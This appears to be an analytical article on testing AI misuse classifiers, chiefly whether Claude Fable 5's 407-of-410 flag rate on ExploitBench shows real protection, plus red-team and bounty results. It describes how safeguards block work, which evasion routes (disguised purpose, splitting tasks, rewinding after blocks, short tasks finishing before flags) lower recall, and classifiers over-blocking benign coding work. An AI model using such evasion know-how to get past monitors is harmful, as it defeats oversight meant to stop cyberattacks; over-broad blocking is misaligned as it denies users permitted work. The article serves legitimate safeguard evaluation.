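# Circularity in Testing Misuse Classifiers on Capability Benchmark Transcripts

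## How a misuse classifier is scored, and what would make the score circular

A misuse classifier is an automated system that monitors a user's prompts, an AI model's replies, or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply) and flags or blocks harmful use. AI developers add such classifiers to their strongest models mainly to keep people from using the models for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. The models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests, but some requests get past this training.

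Developers need to know how much misuse a classifier catches. One convenient way to test this is to run the classifier on a few hundred transcripts from a capability benchmark and count how many it flags. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures what a model can do, such as writing working exploits for published software flaws, and a transcript is the full record of prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results from one run. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 runs on a benchmark of browser exploits. But benchmark tasks state their aim openly, are presented whole and involve known targets. A real attacker may hide the aim, split the work across several requests or target software that nobody has written up. How well the score applies to such an attacker depends on what went into the test, and only some of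 the ways it can mislead are circular.

### From probe to verdict

The usual design has two stages. Anthropic describes the version for cyber misuse in Fable 5's system card, the technical report released with the model. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads internal activations instead of text, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second classifier, a trained language model. The two verdicts together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request then goes to an older, weaker model. Anthropic kept the same commercial arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The public gets the underlying model with strong safeguards under the name Fable, and approved organisations can get the same model as Mythos.

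The fullest account of how such a classifier works concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not hacking. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a probe that takes the guarded model's activations $\psi$ at each token and computes $\sigma(W^\top\psi + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The guarded model computes $\psi$ anyway, so the probe adds little computation. They put this at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, against roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which reads the reply together with the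 prompt. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second model 0.45. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Other developers use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google cascade that sends a sample to a more expensive language model when its probe score falls between two thresholds. *Exstill* (2026) reports that this cascade defers to the larger model on about 8% of traffic and outperforms the larger model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. It also reports that OpenAI guards GPT-5's thinking models against biological misuse with a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model.

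The second stage receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so the system cannot catch more harmful exchanges than the probe does. If a probe sent 95% of harmful exchanges to the second model, and that model confirmed 95% of those (both numbers are invented), the system would catch about 90%.

A written policy determines what the classifier learns to treat as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced this approach, using a "constitution" of plain-language rules for permitted and restricted content to produce labelled training data. For the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most (a jailbreak is a way of prompting or wrapping a model that gets past its safeguards), and added attacks from automated red-teamers. A July 2026 Anthropic post on these safeguards sorts cyber work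 into four bands: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Dual-use requests can serve both defenders and attackers. Writing exploits is high-risk dual use, and Fable 5 is supposed to block it even though security professionals do it every day, because legitimate and malicious requests differ in who is asking and with what authorisation. The score therefore counts any request for a blocked kind of work as harmful, so blocking an exploit request from a penetration tester with a signed contract counts as a correct catch.

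### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The classifier gives each case a score and flags the case if the score reaches a threshold, so both rates depend on where the threshold is set. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. Recall on its own means very little, because a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1.00.

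Developers make this trade-off deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic later moved in the opposite direction for biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, while the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content. A test made only of plainly harmful biology questions might have given the two versions nearly the same recall, even though the new one diverted far fewer of users' requests.

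The false-positive rate is especially important because misuse is rare. In a hypothetical service with a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, a classifier with a recall of 0.99 catches 99 of the harmful sessions. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it also stops about 100,000 harmless sessions; at 0.1%, it stops about 1,000. Researchers do not agree on which false-positive rate to use when measuring recall. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. Cunningham and colleagues mostly set their thresholds so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These limits differ by a factor of a hundred, so the resulting recall figures are not directly comparable. A benchmark made up entirely of exploit tasks contains no harmless cases, so it cannot be used to measure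 a false-positive rate.

The score also depends on the unit of counting. If one flag anywhere in a transcript counts as a catch, longer transcripts give the classifier more chances. A classifier with a 10% chance of firing at each turn would flag 99.5% of 50-turn transcripts if the turns were independent. They are not, so the real effect is smaller. False positives also rise in long harmless sessions for the same reason, but a test without harmless sessions will not show this.

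### What the average hides

Harmful use comes in kinds, and a classifier does better on some kinds than on others. Write $w_k$ for the share of harmful cases that belong to kind $k$, and $r_k$ for the classifier's recall on that kind. Overall recall is then a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Transcripts from a capability benchmark measure only one $r_k$, the one for open, whole tasks against known targets. They contain no information about the other $r_k$ values or any of the weights.

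Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30% of attacks are open, 40% disguise their purpose and 30% are split into harmless-looking parts. If the classifier catches 99% of the open attacks, 80% of the disguised ones and 30% of the split ones, its overall recall is about 0.71. Someone who took the benchmark figure of 99% as overall recall would expect the classifier to miss one attack in a hundred, but it would miss about 29. If we knew only the share of open attacks and the recall on them, overall recall could be anywhere from 0.297 to 0.997, because the classifier might miss or catch all of the remaining 70%.

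The weights also change, because attackers can look for what works, while a benchmark's mix of tasks is fixed. The last two columns of the table assume that half of the people who made open or disguised attacks switch to splitting.

| Kind of attack (invented numbers) | Recall | Share at first | Contribution | Share after the switch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.15 | 0.149 |
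| Disguised | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Split into parts | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.65 | 0.195 |
| All attacks | | 1.00 | 0.707 | 1.00 | 0.504 |

Overall recall drops from 0.71 to 0.50 even though recall on each kind of attack is unchanged. If everyone switched, overall recall would be 0.30. The lowest $r_k$ therefore matters more than the average when people can choose which kind of attack to use, and raising recall on open attacks from 0.99 to 1.00 barely helps.

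A fair objection is that evasion can make the model's help less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two jailbreaks that scatter a request in fragments and garble the reply. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other. An attacker should therefore compare methods by $(1-r_k)v_k$, the chance of getting through multiplied by the fraction of the model's usefulness that survives. If splitting reduced accuracy by about a third, as the milder jailbreak did, its value in the invented example would still be 0.7 × 0.66, or about 0.46, compared with 0.20 for disguise (assuming disguise didn't reduce accuracy) and 0.01 for asking openly. The reduction would have to be much larger to change the attacker's choice. Cunningham and colleagues also found that scattered requests often become detectable once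 the model starts to answer, because the reassembled text resembles ciphers that the classifier's training covered.

A benchmark measures the share of misuse attempts that a classifier flags, not the share of attackers that it stops. These can differ because attackers can retry. At 80% recall, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are hardly independent, however, and banning accounts that trigger the classifier lowers the attacker's chances.

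Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of traffic, either. Pramod and colleagues argue that no written safety specification can cover every harmful intent in advance and that adversaries can invent new ones, so benchmark results probably overestimate actual safety. A developer can still avoid averaging results across kinds of traffic too early. The Gemini probe paper keeps a separate error rate for each kind, and at least one kind, long random traffic, appears in the test data but not in the training or validation data.

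### Four faults that share one name

A test is circular in the strict sense when something that shaped the classifier also shaped the test cases or the answer key, so that part of the high score is built in before anyone runs the test. An unrepresentative sample is a different fault, because the score is correct for the cases tested and the mistake is applying it to other cases. Complaints about benchmark scores tend to confuse the two.

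Shared data is the standard example of strict circularity. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage (their term for spurious relationships that inflate a model's measured performance) from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. In the simplest case, the same example appears in both the training set and the test set. More often the examples differ but come from the same source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to train and test probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On fresh examples from datasets that had also supplied training data, the AUC was 0.997. When Fomin tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training entirely, the AUC was 0.912. The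 first test overstated how well the probes work on unfamiliar datasets, even though its examples had been held out of training.

Circularity is harder to notice when it comes from shared labels. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand x-ray predicts surgery on a broken finger. The surgeons look at the x-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the x-ray influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In genetics, *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* warns that clinicians may have consulted prediction software when they classified the variants later used to test such software. With misuse classifiers, the risk arises when one written policy generates the training labels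 and a language model applying that policy also labels the test. If the policy overlooks a kind of attack, the classifier and the test labels both mark it as harmless, so it isn't counted as a miss. A developer has good reason to check whether a classifier follows its policy, but the result should not be read as the share of attackers caught. Exploit benchmarks largely avoid this problem, because a program checks whether the exploit worked and no grader is needed to recognize that writing one is offensive work.

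Capability benchmarks state the purpose of their tasks openly, which is mainly a sampling problem, although it looks like their most suspicious feature. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, contrast a well-known test prompt, which asks for step-by-step instructions for making money with ransomware, with the sort of question they consider realistic, such as whether one can read a certain Linux file system directly and search it for keys. More generally, Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, find that widely used safety datasets state harmful purposes overtly and contain many near-duplicates. Tuberculosis testing has the same problem. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* explains that studies tend to enrol people who come to a clinic with symptoms. These people carry more of the bacteria that the test detects, so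 its sensitivity (the medical word for recall) may fall substantially in community screening. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that an estimate from a narrow range of patients remains valid for that subgroup, and a recall of 0.99 on tasks with an openly stated purpose is likewise valid for such tasks. The test comes closer to being circular if the training cases also stated their purpose openly, because a classifier that only reacts to tell-tale wording would then score as well as one that recognises the attack.

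The harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model and collects its answers, tends to leave the same instructions, tool names and file paths in every transcript, and a classifier can learn those instead of the attack. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using features of the model's activations. Where a dataset is entirely malicious, recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. Geneticists call the analogous failure type 2 circularity, which *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* describes as a model learning features of the gene and ignoring the specific variant. A recognisable harness makes a misuse test strictly circular if the classifier's training data paired that harness, or a similar one, with harmful labels. Otherwise the harness is one more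 way in which the sample differs from real traffic. A partial check is to run harmless tasks through the same harness, since a classifier that flags those too is probably reacting to the harness.

Kapoor and Narayanan would classify most of these faults as leakage, including the use of a test set that does not come from the population of interest. Their example of that fault is an autism prediction study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. For misuse classifiers, it is useful to separate the faults because they need different fixes. Removing duplicates fixes shared data but doesn't help a test in which every task's purpose is explicit.

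### Coverage and robustness

Distinguishing coverage from robustness resolves much of the disagreement over benchmark scores. Coverage is whether the classifier flags undisguised offensive work of each kind that the policy blocks, and robustness is whether it still does so when someone is trying to avoid it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives each its own section. The coverage section defines overall recall as the share of harmful examples flagged across all categories, so each category is weighted by its share of the harmful examples in the test. The robustness section covers attempts to get around the safeguards with prompts, custom harnesses and multi-agent pipelines. A model working on a capability benchmark is not trying to get past a classifier, so its transcripts bear on coverage.

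Coverage is naturally a percentage, but robustness needs a different unit. The Fable 5 system card describes robustness in terms of the effort, expertise and number of attempts an attacker needs. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red-teamers (people authorised to try to defeat a safeguard) found 13 in 695,000 queries against an older design, which judged prompts and replies separately. Against the final two-stage system, they found one in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. These numbers depend on who is attacking. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most or all harmful tasks, for an intermediate version of the system. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated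 tools.

Coverage is still worth testing, and a low score is more informative than a high one. If a classifier misses undisguised attacks, any attacker can get past it without skill or preparation. The Fable 5.1 system card reports a mild case in which the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, missed some of a set of requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, work that Anthropic regards as more useful to attackers than to defenders.

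## Claude Fable 5 on ExploitBench: 407 of 410 episodes flagged

The clearest published coverage test of this kind is in the cyber chapter of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card reports the underlying model's performance on several hacking benchmarks with its safeguards off and, for one of them, ExploitBench, how many runs Fable 5's safeguards flagged.

### What the model does in an episode

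*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can exploit 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets the patch that fixed it, V8's source code from just before that patch, working builds, a debugger and a short description of the flaw. To build an exploit, it has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking plus a tool call, such as a shell command.

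A program checks each attempt for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley call flags. These flags record the model's progress and are unrelated to a classifier's flags. The last column of the table gives results for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, working without coaching.

| Stage | Capabilities | What the model has to show | Flaws on which Mythos Preview got there |
|---|---|---|---|
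| Coverage | 2 | Its code reaches the patched lines | 41 |
| Triggering | 3 | The vulnerable build crashes or otherwise fails where the fixed one does not | 37 |
| Engine primitives | 4 | It can read or corrupt memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 |
| General primitives | 5 | It can locate, read or write memory outside the sandbox | 21 |
| Takeover | 2 | It controls what the processor runs next, then runs its own code | 18 |

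The task's purpose is explicit from the first message. The prompt names V8 as the target, describes the capabilities to demonstrate and tells the model not to give up on the exploit.

With safeguards off, Mythos 5 gained 10.44 of the 16 capabilities on average and reached full code execution on more than half of the flaws. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. The total matches Mythos 5's test schedule, which had five trials on each of 41 flaws with each of two versions of the harness, one of which prompts the model to continue if it stops early. Anthropic therefore probably ran the classifiers over episodes from Mythos 5 with safeguards off, although it does not say so.

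### From flags to "no uplift"

Anthropic uses results like this one to argue that Fable 5 gives no uplift (extra capability) on cyber tasks over Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The argument has four steps:

1. The classifiers fire consistently on every cyber capability evaluation that Anthropic tried.
2. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8.
3. Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks is therefore nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.
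4. Fable 5 therefore provides no uplift over Opus 4.8.

Evidence for the first step also comes from programs other than V8. For its launch post, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests outright, and the model made no progress on cyber evaluations. The post's footnotes list four such evaluations: Firefox, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench. CyberGym asks the model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws, and the unguarded model reproduced 83.8% of them. OSS-Fuzz gives the model fully patched software with no clue to where a flaw might be, and it awards partial credit for a crash alone. The classifiers evidently also work on other programs and on flaws that the prompt does not identify.

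The third step is nearly right for these tasks, though Opus 4.8 may have useful earlier work to build on if it takes over partway through a session. Anthropic describes such handovers on an ordinary coding benchmark, where Opus 4.8 finished the runs that Fable 5 had begun. It published no ExploitBench scores for such mixed runs.

The fourth step goes from benchmark tasks to cyber tasks in general, and assumes that the classifiers flag real attackers' requests about as reliably as they flag benchmark runs. That is plausible for someone who pastes in a patch and asks for an exploit. The tests provide no evidence about someone who hides the purpose or splits up the work, and according to the launch post, the tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards.

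The conclusion is sensitive to this premise because the two models are so far apart. Let $r$ be the classifiers' recall on attackers' sessions, and let $s_F$ and $s_O$ be the success rates of unguarded Fable 5 and of Opus 4.8. If evasion doesn't reduce the quality of the model's help, and flagged sessions do only as well as Opus 4.8 would, the attacker's gain is

$$(1-r)(s_F-s_O).$$

On the Firefox evaluation, the unguarded model wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, a gap of 79.6 percentage points. If the classifier's recall is 99.3%, an attacker gains about 0.6 points over Opus 4.8 by using Fable 5. The gain is 4 points at 95% recall and 24 at 70%, an invented figure for an attacker who is good at evading the classifier.

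Anthropic based the release on more than this argument. In the same passage of the system card, it refers readers to separate robustness tests, which it calls essential to validating that Fable 5 was safe enough to release. In one of those tests, an automated attacker still got the model to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. The capability evaluations support only the claim that Fable 5 offers almost no uplift to people who ask openly, which is narrower than the claim Anthropic makes.

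### How much 410 episodes can establish

Recall on ExploitBench is 407/410, or 99.3%. If the episodes were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval would be about 97.9% to 99.8%.

They are not independent, because each flaw appears in ten episodes. Ten attempts on the same flaw start from the same patch and are likely to go through similar steps, so a classifier that catches one will probably catch the others. A standard correction gives the effective number of observations as

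$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{410}{1 + 9\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between episodes on the same flaw. Anthropic did not publish the results by flaw, so $\rho$ is unknown. A value of 0.5 would leave about 75 effective observations, and a value of 1 would leave 41.

It is more cautious to count flaws instead of episodes. With only three misses, the classifiers must have flagged at least seven of the ten episodes on every flaw. If a flaw counts as covered when most of its episodes are flagged, all 41 flaws are covered, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 100%. This is still a good result, but it is compatible with the classifiers usually missing work on one V8 flaw in twelve.

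Even the wider interval applies only to flaws like these 41, attempted by this model in this harness. All 41 flaws are in one program, and every episode uses the same prompt template. More trials would narrow the interval but would not make the result more informative about ransomware or network intrusion.

It would also help to know how far the model got in the three episodes that the classifiers missed. If it gave up early, there may have been little to flag, but if it reached full code execution, the classifiers let through a complete browser-engine exploit, and the misses are more serious than their number suggests.

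### The first 27 turns

Turn 27 is early for a V8 exploit. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview first reached the patched code, the lowest stage, at turn 63 on average, and first got engine primitives at turn 139. Most of its successful runs needed 110 to 200 turns to achieve code execution. Mythos 5 may be faster, but a block at turn 27 would probably still come well before a working exploit.

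Shorter tasks are another matter. Anthropic's own robustness tasks include some that need only a few tool calls, and an attacker could finish one of those before the classifiers fired. How likely that is depends on how the first flags were spread over the turns, and Anthropic published only the average. Three hypothetical patterns all give an average of 27:

- If every first flag came at exactly turn 27, a ten-turn session would never trigger one.
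- If the chance of a flag were the same at every turn, about 31% of ten-turn sessions would trigger one.
- If 91% of first flags came at turn 1 and the other 9% at turn 300, about 91% of ten-turn sessions would trigger one.

So the 99.3% recall applies to sessions that may run for up to 300 turns, and recall on ten-turn sessions is almost entirely unknown. The first ten turns of a long episode are a poor guide to it, because the model probably spends most of them reading source code, while a short attack may get to the harmful part at once. An outside partner did find that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, which suggests that very short, openly harmful requests tend to fail too.

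The delay is also relevant to circularity. ExploitBench's prompt template, which explicitly mentions exploits, is in the conversation from the start, so a classifier that had simply learned to recognise the template or react to the word "exploit" should fire at turn 1. The average of 27 turns suggests that in many episodes the classifiers responded to something in the work itself. This inference is tentative because the third pattern above is also possible.

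### Whether the classifiers had seen the benchmark

Anthropic gave extra weight in the classifiers' training data to long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. ExploitBench episodes are long agentic tasks, so the benchmark tests the classifiers on the kind of task their training emphasized. That emphasis was sensible, but it is another reason not to assume the same recall on short exchanges.

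Anthropic does not say whether the training data included transcripts from ExploitBench or any other benchmark, and no published evidence shows whether it did.

Anthropic certainly had the ExploitBench transcripts. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic itself ran all the Claude models on the benchmark and then passed the transcripts to the benchmark's creators. Lee and Brumley's paper covers four Claude models, two versions of the harness and five runs per flaw, or about 1,640 episodes. All of this happened before Fable 5 launched in June.

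If some of those transcripts went into training, the 99.3% flag rate would be strictly circular. Using them only to choose the classifiers' threshold would be a milder form of the same fault. Anthropic could settle the question by stating what it kept out of training and tuning.

### A detector of misuse or of a topic

A high flag rate on exploit tasks could mean only that the classifiers respond to the topic of security, or to low-level programming in general, and would flag harmless work of the same kind. ExploitBench has no harmless episodes, so it cannot test this, but results from ordinary benchmarks can, at least roughly.

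Anthropic published figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and for all user sessions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from outside testers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the figure for Frontier-Bench in *Claude Opus 5*, his review of a later model's system card.

| Where | Kind of work | Share flagged or diverted |
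|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program from its compiled version | 100% |
| ExploitBench | Writing V8 exploits | 99.3% of episodes |
| Frontier-Bench | Software engineering | 42% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with checkable results | About 35% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding at the command line | 20.9% of trials |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8% of tasks |
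| All sessions, early data | Everything | Under 5% |

The units differ, and some of the flags came from the biology classifiers. For instance, most diversions on the Artificial Analysis index were on science questions.

Flags on ProgramBench are correct under Anthropic's policy, even though the benchmark looks like the most damaging entry. The model is given a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The programs include everyday tools such as the SQLite database and the FFmpeg video converter. Anthropic gave no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because its cyber classifiers block this kind of reconstruction. The block applies even when the user is only rebuilding a text-search tool.

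Flags on Frontier-Bench are harder to justify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) treats the benchmark as a test of software engineering and describes one task in which the model turns a drawing of a machine part into a 3D design. Nothing in that description suggests hacking. Some of the roughly 93 Terminal-Bench trials that hit a safety refusal may have involved security work, but Anthropic gives no breakdown of them.

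The classifiers do not flag all code. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, Fable 5 scored 80%, the unguarded model 80.3% and Opus 4.8 69.2%. If the classifiers had diverted many of those tasks to Opus 4.8, Fable 5's score would probably have been noticeably lower. Session length may account for part of the remaining difference between benchmarks. Harmless V8 work in the same harness, such as fixing a display bug, would be a fairer comparison.

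So the topic explanation is largely right, at least if the topic includes both security and work that resembles it. Anthropic's launch post likewise describes classifiers that divert requests "related to cybersecurity". The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all the cybersecurity questions in its tests. A flag rate of 99.3% on exploit writing is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers can tell an attack from legitimate technical work.

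One security advantage of a broad trigger is that it should still catch an attacker who invents an innocent reason for corrupting V8's memory, because the classifier reacts to the work and not the stated reason. It should help less against an attacker who splits the work into pieces, because the separate pieces may not look like security work.

Some of the breadth of Fable 5's classifiers may also be unnecessary. Opus 5 came with narrower classifiers, which let users search source code for vulnerabilities but still block exploit writing and penetration testing. Anthropic expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and Mowshowitz reports that the rate on Frontier-Bench fell from 42% to 5%. If the narrower classifiers still flagged about 99% of ExploitBench episodes, that would be much better evidence that classifiers can recognise exploit writing than the original result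 was.

### The case for testing this way

A developer can use stored benchmark transcripts to check cheaply whether retraining a classifier has opened a gap, which is a good argument for using them. Developers have to run capability benchmarks anyway to find out how dangerous a model is, and they can reuse the same episodes after each retraining. Lee and Brumley put the average cost of an episode with Mythos Preview at about $204, or $299 with coaching, so 410 new episodes would cost roughly $100,000 at those prices. Running a revised classifier over stored transcripts costs far less, even though an activation probe needs the model to process the text again. Anthropic says that its updated safeguards for Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and a change like that is a good time to repeat the test.

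The model is also known to be capable of these tasks. When a red-teamer fails to get an exploit out of a guarded model, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been unable to write it. On ExploitBench, the unguarded model achieved full code execution on more than half of the flaws, so many of the transcripts contain working attacks. A mechanical grader confirmed the attacks, and people outside Anthropic wrote it and chose the flaws. Because Lee and Brumley published their code and containers, outsiders can run the same tasks against the public model and see how often its safeguards block them.

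Most importantly, a bad result would have been decisive evidence against the classifiers. If they had flagged only 300 of the 410 episodes, someone openly asking for a browser exploit would have had a better than one-in-four chance of getting past them.

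## The same safeguards against people trying to defeat them

People have also tried to evade the classifiers that flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes. Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had outside teams, bounty hunters and an automated attacker try to get past its cyber safeguards, and some of them partly succeeded. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported another way past the safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline for nearly three weeks.

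### Tasks that weaker models could already do

Most of the testing used offensive tasks that Anthropic wrote for it, such as exploiting software flaws, building ransomware and worms, and compromising a target system. Some tasks need only a few tool calls, while others need a long session. Anthropic made every task easy enough that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are both older and weaker than Fable 5, could usually complete it. A tester's failure would therefore suggest that the safeguards had stopped them.

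A success in these tests shows that the safeguards let something through, but not that the attacker gained anything, since an older model could have done the same task. Harder tasks are probably harder to get past the safeguards, because they usually take more steps and give the classifiers more chances to fire, but these tests do not measure how much harder.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It was less worried about task-specific jailbreaks, which unlock a single task, than about universal ones.

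### What the testers achieved

Several of the tests used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and not Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
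| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one jailbreak, about five on seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreak |
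| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, because it attacked the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model.

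The institute cautioned that these results were interim, that the testing window was short, and that it had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks. It therefore warned against comparing Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models based on how long the institute had needed. The window was also too short to show whether the classifiers met Anthropic's standard of several days on long tasks.

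The unnamed partner's score of zero looks much better, but it came from 30 jailbreaks that were already public, which a developer can collect and train against. The institute's red-teamers developed their own jailbreaks and got answers to single questions within hours, so the partner's score was a poor guide to how the safeguards would handle a new jailbreak.

Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit allows the closest comparison with a capability benchmark. Fable 5 had made no progress on the Firefox evaluation when nobody tried to evade its classifiers, so their coverage of this kind of work was apparently excellent. Trajectory Labs, a skilled team, still got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw on the same evaluation behind nearly the same safeguards. The team had developed its approach on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

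The bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 public attempts took around 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds each on average, so many were probably quick tries. Participants could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. At the public bounty's success rate of 2 in 100,000, the private bounty's 2,000 submissions would have produced 0.04 successes on average, so its result of zero is almost no evidence of whether Fable 5 was harder to break than the substitute.

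The substitute also used a different probe. The public bounty had the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5, but a probe reads the activations of one particular model, so Anthropic had to train another for Opus 4.8 on the same data. If one probe misses attacks that the other catches, the two systems' results will differ. Anthropic published no comparison of the probes.

Independent tests of single requests agree with the better results in the table. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran four families of automated attack against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. Depending on the attack family, 0% to 0.6% of cyber attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 0.5% to 18.5% against Opus 4.8.

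Franco warns against treating refusal and robustness as the same thing. Under the most successful attack, the success rates across all subjects were 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.5% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew any reply, the rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The second comparison is relevant to how the model behaves once it engages. But an empty reply is a success for a safeguard, so if the classifiers caused the empty replies, excluding those replies removes the classifiers' contribution. Franco did not model the full set of production safeguards, so it is unclear how much of Fable 5's advantage came from its classifiers.

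### An attacker that can start again

Anthropic's automated attacker is a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing. In each run, it has up to 400 turns to try to get the target model to complete one of the short cyber tasks. It can rewind or restart the conversation after a block, which also lets it split the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5.

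These three figures are reasonably comparable because the attacker and the tasks were the same. Fable 5 is the most capable of the three models, so weaker skills cannot explain its low figure. Whatever else differed between the models, this kind of attacker got far less out of Fable 5.

It is less clear how well the 5% carries over to other attackers. Anthropic developed the agent as part of its work on improving the classifiers. If the automated attacks in the classifiers' training data included earlier ones by this agent, the 5% partly reflects how well the classifiers had learned its attack patterns, and the test is circular in the strict sense. Anthropic does not say whether it kept the agent's attacks or the tasks out of training.

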